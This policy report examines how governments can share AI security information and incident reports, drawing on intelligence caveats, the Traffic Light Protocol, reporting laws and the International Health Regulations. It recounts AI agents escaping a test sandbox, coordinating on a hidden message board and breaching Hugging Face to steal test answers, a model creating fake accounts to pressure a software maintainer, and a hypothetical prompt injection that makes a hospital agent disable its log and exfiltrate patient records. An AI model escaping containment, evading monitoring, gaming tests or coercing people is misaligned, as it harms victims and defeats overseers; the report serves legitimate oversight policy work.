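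Governments already use different channels for different material. When Britain and Canada renewed their AI partnership in October 2026, they planned to send sensitive reporting through "appropriate Five Eyes channels" and to hold regular exchanges on evaluation methods and emerging risks, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). A Japanese or Kenyan institute could join the exchanges on methods without getting access to the Five Eyes channels. Thurnherr's tiers are a good starting point for deciding which channel to use for an item, and the sender can then use the decision rule to choose which partners receive it.

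### The rules intelligence services use

For decades, intelligence services have tried to keep some control over information after sharing it. They begin with "need to know", which limits readers inside each agency to people who need the information for a particular task. A security clearance or senior rank is not enough. In an AI exchange, the engineer who protects a health service's computers might need the signs of an attack, while the minister's adviser might need only the number of hospitals affected.

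A compartment, which is a separately controlled set of information open only to named people or partners, extends this to whole bodies of information. An exchange might keep one compartment for attacks on safeguards and another for biological risks, and admit France to both but Singapore only to the first. A thief or a hostile new minister in Singapore would then find none of the exchange's material on biological risks. The list of members also records which partner holds what, which the sender will want to know quickly if that partner's politics change.

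Under originator control, whoever supplied the information decides who else may see it and for what purpose. Between governments, this produces the third-party rule, which bars a recipient from passing information to another country without the sender's consent. If Britain sends Canada an evaluation finding, Canadian officials must ask Britain before they show it to Japan or use it in a prosecution. *Making International Intelligence Cooperation Accountable* (Born, Leigh and Wills, 2015) treats the two terms as names for one principle and calls it the cornerstone of sharing between intelligence services.

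Intelligence services write the conditions on the document as caveats. Canada's security intelligence service has used one that describes a report as "loaned to your agency/department in confidence" and forbids the recipient to distribute any of it without the originator's consent. In another, the service asks a foreign government not to use its information to support a detention or prosecution without formal consultation. A sender with particular worries can demand an assurance, a written promise that the recipient makes before it receives anything. Born and colleagues consider assurances the better safeguard, but add that services hesitate to ask for them because the request suggests distrust.

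Born and colleagues acknowledge that a service cannot ensure that a partner respects its caveats, and rarely knows for certain how the partner uses its information. A sender that discovers a breach usually punishes it by sending less in future. That threat deters a government that expects to need further reports, but has little effect on one that is about to leave the exchange, or on a leader who does not regard himself as bound, as when Trump passed the Middle Eastern partner's intelligence to Russian officials in 2017.

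The third-party rule can protect a government that misuses information. Some intelligence services treat their own country's oversight body as a third party, so a parliamentary committee needs a foreign agency's permission to read what that agency supplied. A service that wants to avoid scrutiny can privately encourage the agency to refuse. Review bodies in Canada, the Netherlands and Norway have rejected the view that overseers are third parties, and Born and colleagues recommend that services cover their oversight bodies in agreements with foreign partners.

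An AI exchange should do so from the start, because after a change of government those overseers may be the only people outside the executive who can see how it uses its partners' information. Born and colleagues also suggest that an overseer in one country could ask its counterpart in another to check whether a service had obeyed the caveats and to report back only an unclassified conclusion. As of 2015, they had found no example of overseers cooperating in this way on a particular case.

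A more dependable method is to leave out the most dangerous details. American agencies write some reports with a tearline, below which the text gives the substance without the sources and methods, so officials can release that part separately. *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, a 2012 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates American intelligence, requires such a version for most threat reports marked for originator control. The tearline version must agree with the original report, and agencies should write it for as many readers as the law and the protection of sources allow.

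The directive also contains procedures that an AI exchange could copy almost unchanged. A reader who needs a releasable version can ask for one and suggest wording. The originating agency generally has seven days to answer a routine request and 24 hours for an urgent one. If it refuses, it must give reasons, and the requester can appeal. If the agency changes its view of a source's credibility, it must tell everyone who received the releasable version. The directive makes exceptions, including for some information from foreign governments, so a partner that wants the Americans to circulate its material should write the releasable version itself.

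A releasable version can still reveal too much. If only three people knew about a flaw, the mere existence of a government warning may identify its source. A skilled attacker may also be able to work out a method from a description of its effects. The writer has to consider what a hostile expert could infer from the text as well as what it states.

| Rule | What it prevents | What a receiving government can still do |
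|---|---|---|
| Need to know | Casual reading, and leaks by staff who had no use for the item | Appoint new readers and decide that they need it |
| Compartments | One leak exposing everything | Open every compartment to which it belongs |
| Originator control and the third-party rule | Onward sharing by officials who follow the rules | Use or pass on its copy, perhaps without the sender finding out |
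| Tearlines | Exposure of details that the recipient never received | Publish or misuse the shorter text, or infer some of what is missing |

If a receiving government decides to ignore the rules, only the information the sender withheld is safe. Promises and markings are still useful in ordinary years, when officials want to comply and need to know how.

### The Traffic Light Protocol

Companies and cybersecurity teams use a simpler scheme that requires no clearances. The *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, published by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, sets out colour labels that senders put on emails and documents.

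| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients of the organisation who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

A recipient who wants to share more widely must get explicit permission from the source, so the protocol is a light form of originator control. It mainly prevents honest mistakes. For example, a hospital engineer who receives an AMBER warning knows that she may tell the hospital's clients if they need it to protect themselves, but may not post it online.

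Governments would have to tighten several definitions before using the labels for AI. For a team with national responsibilities, "clients" include its constituents, so a national AI institute could, within the rules, pass an AMBER report to a domestic developer that competes with the company in the report. An "organisation" can include all the members of an information-sharing body, so even AMBER+STRICT might let a report circulate throughout the exchange. If nobody defines the "community" for GREEN, recipients should assume it means the whole cybersecurity and defence community. The agreement between partner governments should name the offices that each label covers.

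The labels also have no legal force against a government. FIRST states that they are not a formal classification scheme and are not meant to affect freedom-of-information laws. A court could order an institute to release a document marked RED if no exemption applied. A sender therefore needs to know the disclosure law and the politics of the recipient's country, and should check both again after an election.

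### Giving an answer without the data

Sometimes a partner needs only a fact, not the material behind it. For example, a health ministry may want to know whether a new model resists a particular attack. It doesn't need the text of the attack, and the developer does not want to hand over the model. The sender can answer in several ways without putting a copy of either in a foreign archive.

The simplest option is to describe sensitive material in enough detail for others to judge the result. For test sets about weapons or cyberattacks, ISED recommends that evaluators explain how they made and checked the questions, and provide summary data and perhaps synthetic examples. A partner can then decide whether the test was sound, but cannot repeat it exactly and has to trust the evaluator's account of the score.

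Visitors can also test a model on the developer's premises and leave with their findings but not the model. The leading companies now accept this in principle, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to make the results useful. The terms are still in dispute. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI made a similar commitment days later. But both companies have sought significant control over what evaluators publish, according to people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026).

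The companies fear that visiting evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion include having employees watch them work and barring them from working at two laboratories at once. One person with experience of such dealings told Reuters that evidence about a model's risks can overlap with what a company considers crucial intellectual property, which leads to arguments and redactions. A foreign government's testers could expect at least as much suspicion. On-site testing is practical today, but the partner learns only what the host lets its visitors take away.

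Testers can avoid travelling by sending questions to the model over the internet. This is the most mature method, and for a released model it may require only an ordinary account. Deeper access, such as inspecting the model's internal activity or retraining it, produces more reliable findings but gives a dishonest partner more chance to tamper with the model or steal it. The developer can read the testers' questions, and a government testing whether a model helps with biological weapons may not want a foreign company's servers to record them.

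The position paper *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that a good evaluation must protect the secrets of both the model's owner and the evaluator. It argues that existing methods do this inadequately, especially for the evaluator.

Secure computing is meant to close that gap. In one approach, both sides load encrypted material into a protected area of a processor that neither can inspect, and only the agreed result comes out. Chip makers already sell such hardware, but the parties have to trust the manufacturer and whoever has physical possession of the machine. Cryptographic methods can compute on data that stays encrypted throughout. They require less trust but far more computing, so they have suited small models better than frontier ones. Governments could use secure computing for narrow questions, such as whether two of them have recorded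 the same attack, sooner than for a full evaluation of a frontier model.

A sender can withdraw all of these services except the written description. If a partner's new government looks hostile, the partner keeps the answers it has already received but gets no more. But the owner has to limit and record queries, because someone who asks enough narrow questions may be able to reconstruct the secret.

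The sender's ability to withdraw access is a weakness for the receiver, as it was for Ukraine in March 2025. Receivers should insist on their own copies of whatever they would need in an emergency, chiefly alerts and repair instructions, and can more safely accept query access for the rest. A shared body might also hold the full version for everyone, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with states' secret submissions.

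### One incident, sorted

Suppose a company in a ten-member exchange sells an AI agent that maintains hospital computers. Criminals hide instructions on a web page. At three hospitals abroad, the agent reads the page and follows the instructions, switching off its own activity log and copying patient records to an outside server. The company reports the incident to its host government and adds that the instructions also work on two competitors' agents. The host government must decide what to send to the nine other members.

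The categories that developers use among themselves help to divide the file into parts that different partners can use. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes a March 2025 agreement under which members exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. In this file, the hidden instructions exploit a vulnerability, the criminals and their server are a threat, and the agent's ability to disable its own log may be a capability of concern.

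The next table applies the decision rule with the same 4% annual risk for each recipient. Each benefit is the total for everyone on the list. The figures for benefits, harms and how long the information stays sensitive are again invented.

| Part of the file | Recipients | Years sensitive | Benefit | Harm | Expected harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | All nine | 5 | 72 | 20 | 16.8 | Send |
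| Server addresses and traces to look for in logs | All nine | 1 | 81 | 30 | 9.2 | Send |
| How often the attack works on each agent | Three with strong testing institutes | 2 | 18 | 40 | 8.7 | Send |
| Text of the hidden instructions, before a fix | All nine | 5 | 36 | 100 | 84.1 | Withhold |
| The same text, before a fix | Three with strong testing institutes | 5 | 30 | 100 | 45.8 | Withhold |
| The same text, after a fix | Three with strong testing institutes | 1 | 30 | 100 | 11.5 | Send |
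| Model weights | One close ally | 5 | 10 | 1,000 | 184.6 | Withhold |

All nine partners receive the alert. It names the affected product and versions, explains that hidden text on web pages can take control of the agent, and advises hospitals to cut off the agent's internet access until the company issues a fix. The host government could then publish the alert, since the benefit of 72 would far exceed the harm of 20 even if that harm were certain. All nine also receive the server addresses, marked AMBER so that each government can pass them to its hospitals.

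One case shows how much an institute can make public. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had gone beyond the limits of their task and acted against real people. Its follow-up, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), explained that the agents had internet access and described the changes that followed: tighter control of that access, live monitoring and a reassessment of how the institute designs its tests. Other testers can check their own arrangements against that list without knowing the methods the agents used.

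It is difficult to decide who should receive the text of the hidden instructions. Six of the nine partners could do almost nothing with it, so sending it to them adds only 6 to the benefit but 38 to the expected harm. The other three have strong testing institutes that could use it to check other products. Until the flaw is fixed, the host government's testers can instead run the instructions against agents those three partners nominate and tell them which ones failed. The affected competitors need the text immediately to repair their products, so the company or the host government should send it to them directly, with a strict limit on who may read it. The three institutes can have the text once the competitors have issued fixes and most customers have installed them.

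The calculation does not cover some parts of the file. Only the governments of the countries where hospitals were attacked need to know which ones. No partner needs the patients' records. If an informant identified the criminals, the police in the country where the criminals live may need a name, while everyone else can use a version that leaves out how the host government learned it.

### What compartments can hide

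Dividing information among readers makes it harder for anyone to see a pattern. The national commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 found this in American intelligence. *Intelligence sharing practices in international organizations* quotes its finding that the biggest obstacle to analysis that draws on every source was the "human or systemic resistance to sharing information". The CIA had known since early 2000 about two of the future hijackers and their links to al-Qaeda, but the FBI did not begin looking for them until late August 2001. The commission also criticised the need-to-know principle because it assumes that officials can tell in advance who will need a piece of information.

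The same thing could easily happen with AI. Britain might see an agent switch off its log in a bank, Japan in a port and Kenya in a tax office. Each country might treat its case as a minor fault, though together the three would suggest that a widely used model has learned to avoid monitoring. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks sharing information and incidents second in importance among its proposals. It describes the lessons of attacks and failures as "currently learned in isolation and shared inconsistently, if at all".

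Sharing everything would risk exposing too much. American agencies widened access to their networks after 2001, and in 2010 Chelsea Manning, a junior army analyst, was able to copy about 250,000 diplomatic cables and give them to WikiLeaks. The commission had recommended something narrower. It wanted agencies to separate information from its sources when they first wrote a report, and to begin with the version that most people could read. Congress took up the subject in the 2004 intelligence reform act, and FAS's *DNI Directive Promotes Use of “Tearline” Documents* links the later directive on tearlines to that act.

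Most patterns would show up in a shared index. For every incident and near miss, the reporting government would give all partners the date, the product and version, the type of workplace, what the system did, the general kind of attack and someone to contact. The British, Japanese and Kenyan entries would all contain the words "disabled its own log", and an analyst in any member country could notice the match and ask for more. The American deadlines of 24 hours and seven days, along with the requirement to give reasons for a refusal and the right to appeal it, would stop the contact person from ignoring the request.

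A partner that turned hostile would learn from the index which products fail most often and in which industries, so entries should not identify victims or contain enough detail to repeat an attack. Officials may also overclassify entries out of habit, although in the United States ODNI's *ICD 710* tells originators to use the least restrictive controls that apply.

Analysts will still miss patterns that depend on details nobody thought to index, such as an unusual phrase that appears in attacks on three unrelated models. Finding these patterns requires reading the full files from every compartment. A small team could do this, but a leak from that team would be the worst leak the exchange could suffer, and its members would be subject to the law of whichever government hosted them.

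## Getting reports from developers by more than one route

In the simplest exchange, each developer reports to its host government, which informs the partner governments. The developer deals with only one authority, and few people see the sensitive details. But the host government can then cut off its partners. It can lose interest and stop passing reports on, or it can forbid the developer to tell foreigners anything.

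News of an incident can also get out by other routes, and a hostile host government cannot close all of them.

| Route | What a foreign partner can learn | If the host government loses interest | If the host government forbids disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty to report to another jurisdiction | Incidents above that law's threshold | Still works | The developer has to break one law or the other |
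| Access agreement with a foreign evaluator | What a model can do and what goes wrong in tests | Works while the developer is willing | Stops |
| Exchange among companies | Little, unless the companies also brief foreign governments | Still works among the companies | Stops for foreign members |
| Reports from victims and users | Harm that people notice outside the developer | Still works | Still works for victims abroad |
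| Whistleblowers | What a developer or government has concealed | Still works | Works only if someone takes a serious legal risk |
| Public disclosure | What a company, victim or evaluator decides to publish | Still works | Continues only from people outside the host's reach |

Suppose, using invented figures, that a foreign legal duty, a foreign evaluator, victims and whistleblowers each have a 30% chance of bringing a given incident to a partner's attention. If the chances are independent, at least one route works 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴). A ban that closes the first two routes lowers that to 51%, while an exchange that relied on the host government alone would receive no reports. The real gain would be smaller because the routes are not fully independent. For example, a developer that has not noticed an incident cannot report it to either a regulator or an evaluator.

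### Legal duties in Europe and three American states

A government can require reports from developers based elsewhere by making reporting a condition of doing business in its market, as the European Union does. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A Code of Practice sets out how, and developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply. In the United States, California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

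| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | A serious incident, such as a death, disruption of critical infrastructure or a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days | Governor's Office of Emergency Services |
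| New York RAISE Act | The same as in California | 72 hours | New York State |

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that all three states define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

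European officials should also receive much fuller reports than the American state laws require. According to the Future of Life Institute, signatories to the Code describe the chain of events, the harm, the model's part in it, the root cause and the corrective action. They send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Arnold and Llerena note that the state laws require little more than a date and a short summary.

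A report filed in Brussels or Sacramento helps a third country only if the authorities there are allowed to share it. Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements with them. But the article refers to foreign "regulatory authorities", and Britain's AISI is not a regulator. The British government should therefore decide in advance which office could receive the reports.

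California is less useful to foreign governments because SB 53 does not list them among the recipients of its incident reports. The state may send the reports to its legislature, its governor, state agencies and the federal government, so a partner abroad would have to get them from Washington. Some state laws also restrict what agencies may share from developers' assessments of their own internal use of models, a limit that Arnold and Llerena criticise with Illinois in mind. Before relying on reports filed in New York or Illinois, a partner should get written confirmation of what those states may send abroad.

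Few other governments could match the European duty. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. Only 22% of the relevant provisions they found were in binding law, and incident reports mostly went through channels that governments had built for other purposes. They also discuss the views of the policy writer Anton Leicht, who considers European enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile and doubts that international agreements can bind the US government. A developer might well abandon a small market rather than accept a burdensome duty there. A small country could instead ask only for a copy of the non-sensitive part of whatever the developer files with the EU.

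### Access for foreign evaluators

An evaluator with access to a model can find problems that no law requires the developer to report, and can find them before release. But this access usually depends on the developer's goodwill. Anthropic launched its Mythos 5.1 model on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to AISI, although comparable American organisations had tested it, according to a Financial Times story relayed in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests.

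British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies. Anthropic gave no public reason for skipping the tests. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* points out that this may have been a one-off decision, since AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only days earlier. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing the older Mythos 5 the same week, after months of talks.

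Researchers at the University of Surrey advise countries to negotiate guarantees of access with other governments rather than through commercial contracts. A guarantee from the US government would help against obstruction by US officials, which a contract with Anthropic cannot override. But the guarantee would help less if Anthropic itself were reluctant, and a later administration could abandon it, so an evaluator is safer with both a guarantee and a contract.

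### The companies' own exchange

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement of March 2025 limits both what its six member companies share and how they may use the information they receive. They may use it only for safety and security, and the nine permitted uses include improving safeguards, designing evaluations and preparing for incidents. The legal arrangements also protect intellectual property and are meant to keep the companies within competition law.

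By February 2026, members of the Frontier Model Forum had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and improved safety protocols, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. They had also used the exchange to develop datasets that test how models handle questions with both legitimate and dangerous uses. The Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier companies, and to build channels to governments "as needed". It published no count of the items shared, so outsiders cannot tell how active the exchange is.

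Foreign governments benefit from this exchange mainly indirectly. If Microsoft learns from OpenAI about a new jailbreak and fixes its own model, Microsoft's customers in Kenya are safer even if the Kenyan government hears nothing about it. But the nine permitted uses do not include passing information to governments, and the Frontier Model Forum takes no part in mandatory incident reporting. A single US government order could also affect all six members.

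### How the Hugging Face breach came to light

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure how well the agents could carry out cyberattacks, and had confined them to an environment without internet access. They escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and searched for the answers to the test. Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents found a hidden message board that other agents had set up, and that 700 joined the attack.

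Hugging Face, the victim of an intrusion by an autonomous agent, reported it before the agent's developer did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described the intrusion, which had happened earlier that week. Hugging Face had also told law enforcement, but did not know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

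OpenAI apparently did not know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until it read that company's disclosure, Fortune (2026) reported. If Hugging Face had stayed silent, no reporting law could have helped until OpenAI found the breach itself. OpenAI's technical report lists two earlier signs, both involving Artifactory, a system for storing software packages. Agents used it to communicate in unexpected ways in May and compromised it in early July, causing an outage.

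A deputy director of California's emergency office told state legislators on 10 August that the office had decided the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The breach had caused no deaths or injuries and little financial damage, so only the deception category could still apply. Arnold and Llerena explain that this category is hard to apply because the agents broke out of their environment but may not have tried to hide it from OpenAI, and because it is debatable whether a theft of test answers shows an increased risk of catastrophe. An official would need details of the breach to decide whether it must be reported, but the report is meant to supply those details.

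OpenAI notified EU authorities, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The European Code includes serious cybersecurity breaches among reportable incidents, so nobody had to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI or made a catastrophe more likely. But the EU did not require an independent investigation or oblige OpenAI to share the lessons with other developers.

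OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. According to Mission Local, they could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. Their report explained very little about the company, although it explained a great deal about the agents.

### Victims and whistleblowers

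Hugging Face had the expertise to recognise an AI agent at work, but many victims would lack it. A hospital or town council may see only a strange login. In September 2026, Reuters linked OpenAI to a hijacking of a German website by agents in May. The hijacking had gone undisclosed for months.

Partner governments can make reporting easier by each running a public channel for incidents, open to people who do not know which model was involved. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes systems that take reports from companies, users, victims and anyone else who knows of an incident, and that can include near misses. Officials can use the reports to discover new risks and check whether safeguards work. Kenya, for example, could run a channel for Kenyan victims without permission from the US government. Yet Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed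 24 countries in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

Employees can report incidents that never leave a laboratory, which outside victims cannot. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*, unnamed sources told Reuters that OpenAI's models had behaved oddly throughout the testing and that one agent had left notes on how to escape. SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. An employee who went to AISI or the European AI Office instead could not count on that protection.

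The law's whistleblower protections also leave out contractors. Legislators removed them before passing the law, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Contractors often run the tests in which things go wrong, and ITPro traced incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to misconfigurations by a single outside testing firm. The governments that signed the Paris Declaration promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. They should open these channels to contractors and foreign employees, and explain that a government cannot shield anyone from prosecution in another country.

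### An incident that a government found for itself

AISI learned of the July 2026 incident in its own cyber tests without waiting for a developer's report. According to Schwab and colleagues, its staff recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions against real systems and people in ten test runs. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes one case in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

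The institute published what had happened, then replayed the scenario to find out why. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. AISI controlled the test and held the logs, whereas OpenAI's outside investigators were limited to the dates and questions they had agreed with the company.

This made the institute a faster and fuller source than any of the reporting laws, but it was also investigating its own mistake in giving the agents internet access. An institute embarrassed by a mistake like this might keep quiet, and a future British government might order it to. If Anthropic had refused the institute access to Mythos 5, as it later did with Mythos 5.1, the institute would have found nothing about Mythos 5.

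### GovAI's seven recommendations

In its brief, GovAI cites the summer's events in arguing for changes to American state laws and the EU rules. It recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends requiring an independent investigation of sufficiently serious cases. In the Hugging Face case, such an investigation could have covered the questions that METR and Redwood agreed not to examine.

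Investigators also need evidence, so GovAI wants more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever runs it, and rules on which data developers must preserve. Hugging Face waited five days to learn whose agents had attacked it, and found out because OpenAI volunteered the information. Better tracing would be especially valuable across borders, because a victim abroad might never find out if the developer's government wanted the incident kept quiet.

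Under the remaining proposals, regulators would try out safe harbours, which protect companies from some legal consequences if they report problems early and candidly. Developers would have to plan repairs, regulators would check that the repairs were made, and other companies would learn from the problems.

Requiring a report on every blocked payment or refused command could bury the serious reports, as the Frontier Model Forum worries, but models rarely escape from a test environment, so a regulator could easily read a report on each escape. According to research that Schwab and colleagues cite, neither SB 53 nor the EU rules currently require near-miss reports or combine related incidents that are each too small to report. None of the seven recommendations would oblige a regulator to tell another country, so an exchange would need to add that duty.

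### How a host government can still block the flow

The United States can cut off foreign access to AI models quickly, as it did in June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in America, access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. The EU had been offered Mythos early that month after weeks of negotiation, but lost the offer within days.

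The department lifted the order on 30 June (Chatham House, *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). The order's legal basis was doubtful, because the department had long advised companies that remote use of software is not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued, but a lawsuit offers little protection against an order that lasts less than three weeks.

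Officials can also act in private. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the government does not publish orders of this type. The public learned of this one because Anthropic announced it. When the national testing institutes met in Seoul in July, delegates asked for access to relevant information from the US government before it took similar steps, according to Yoo's *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (2026).

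Executive Order 13526, which governs most American classification, covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. It would not normally cover a developer's own incident log, but it could cover the results of a joint test with an intelligence agency. A developer that does all its dangerous-capability testing with such an agency may therefore have little that it can lawfully show a foreign partner.

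Informal pressure requires no legal authority. In talks that began in the summer of 2026 and stayed secret for months, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the US government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), the administration asked the companies to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Among other things, intelligence officials feared that China might steal the results.

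On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They were restricting access to the findings and withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They did not mention a request to pause or a report to any other government.

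There was a good case for hiding the methods, which could have helped attackers everywhere, but a weaker one for delaying the warning. In early December, American agencies urged organisations to move quickly to newer encryption without these weaknesses. Foreign banks and ministries use the same vulnerable systems, and they lost months of preparation unless Washington privately warned their governments.

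The other routes would have been little help. No model had caused an incident, so there was no victim and probably no duty to report. The models were unreleased, so a foreign evaluator would have needed early access to them and a reason to test their mathematics. The only remaining route was a whistleblower. An exchange meant to cover dangerous discoveries as well as accidents needs a separate commitment from host governments to send an alert.

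The same agency also influences the companies' products. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally delays their release, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. A developer waiting for approval therefore has a reason not to annoy US officials by briefing the British government first.

### The costs of many routes

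One event can generate several reports. The Hugging Face breach produced a disclosure from the victim, an announcement and a technical report from OpenAI, a notice to the EU and an outside investigation. Partners that counted each report separately would record five incidents instead of one. The first authority to hear of an incident should give it a reference number for everyone else to use. Duplicate reports are still useful because partners can compare them to find errors and omissions. For example, Fortune dates the attack to 9 July, while ITPro, citing Reuters, dates the agents' first escape to between 11 and 13 July.

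Meeting several reporting deadlines can also burden the people trying to contain an incident. Arnold and Llerena suggest that, when a quick report would interfere with the response, a company could send a simple notice first and the details after it has dealt with the problem. If governments accepted the same first notice, a developer could use a single page to notify New York, California and Brussels. Without a common form, its lawyers might send every authority only what the least demanding law requires.

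Conflicting legal duties are a more serious problem. A developer might owe the EU a root-cause analysis while the US government forbids it to give technical information to foreigners. The June order covered access to models, not incident reports, but American export law defines technology to include information necessary for producing or using a product, and a future official might try to apply that definition to incident reports. Partners should ask host governments to confirm now, in writing, that developers may send safety alerts and the reports they owe under foreign law. A later government could withdraw that permission, but its partners would at least have warning.

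More recipients also mean more possible leaks. If five authorities hold a full technical report that stays sensitive for a year, and each has the 4% risk of a leak assumed earlier, the chance of at least one leak is about 18%. Developers can safely send alerts by every route, but they should send the full report to at most two authorities, including at least one outside their home country.

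## Writing notification duties that leave governments little discretion

When a developer's report reaches the host government, officials still have to decide whether to tell other countries. If a previous government promised only to share serious incidents "where appropriate", its successor can stay silent without breaking the promise. It has much less discretion if the duty specifies which events to report, which office must report them, to whom and by when.

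Public health has the longest record of such duties. The International Health Regulations, which bound 197 parties at the end of 2025, require governments to tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about events that could spread disease across borders.

### What SARS changed

Before 2005, governments had to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever, and WHO depended mainly on what they chose to tell it. Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) exposed both limits. The first known patients fell ill in the Chinese province of Guangdong in November 2002. Rumours reached WHO over the following months, but China did not send its first official report until 11 February 2003. Later that month an infected doctor from Guangdong stayed at a Hong Kong hotel, where other guests caught the virus and carried it to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada.

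In April a military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, told journalists that Beijing was understating its cases. The government dismissed the health minister and the city's mayor, and raised Beijing's count from 37 to 339. SARS killed 774 people worldwide. China had said almost nothing for three months, which the old Regulations allowed because SARS was not on their list of notifiable diseases. WHO's members therefore extended the duty to any dangerous event, whatever its cause, and let WHO act on information from other sources.

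### From a local report to an international warning

Each country names a national focal point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour. The office gathers information from hospitals, ports and ministries and sends urgent messages to WHO. The current International Health Regulations require governments to confirm its contact details every year. In an AI exchange, a missed confirmation would be an early sign that a new government had left the office unstaffed.

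Officials use the decision instrument in Annex 2 of the Regulations to decide whether they must report an event. They must always report even a single case of four diseases: smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS. For any other event, they answer four questions. Is the impact on public health serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Is there a significant risk of international spread? Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade? If they answer yes to any two, they must notify WHO.

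| Step | Deadline | What a reluctant government can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Assess an urgent event | 48 hours | Treat the first reports as rumours |
| Notify WHO | 24 hours after the assessment | Answer no to three of the four questions |
| Reply when WHO asks about an unofficial report | 24 hours | Acknowledge the request and add very little |
| Tell WHO about a risk found in another country | 24 hours, as far as practicable | Plead that it was not practicable |

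The 48-hour limit comes from a WHO briefing note. With the 24-hour deadline that follows, a government can take three days to report and still comply fully. According to the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*, Britain's focal point seeks the health department's approval before it reports a listed disease, and its 24 hours start when a laboratory confirms the case. A minister could therefore delay a report further by withholding approval. The clock for an AI notification duty should start when the government receives the developer's report, and the focal point should not need anyone's permission to notify.

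Governments notify WHO of health events often enough that doing so carries little shame. They reported 4,861 events between 2007 and 2022, and WHO declared seven international emergencies in that time, or about one for every 700 reports. These figures come from slides by the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO, 2023), which is also WHO's regional office for the Americas. WHO also looks for outbreaks itself, and in an average month its staff scan 60,000 pieces of information, find about 1,000 relevant signals and refer 40 to the emergency programme.

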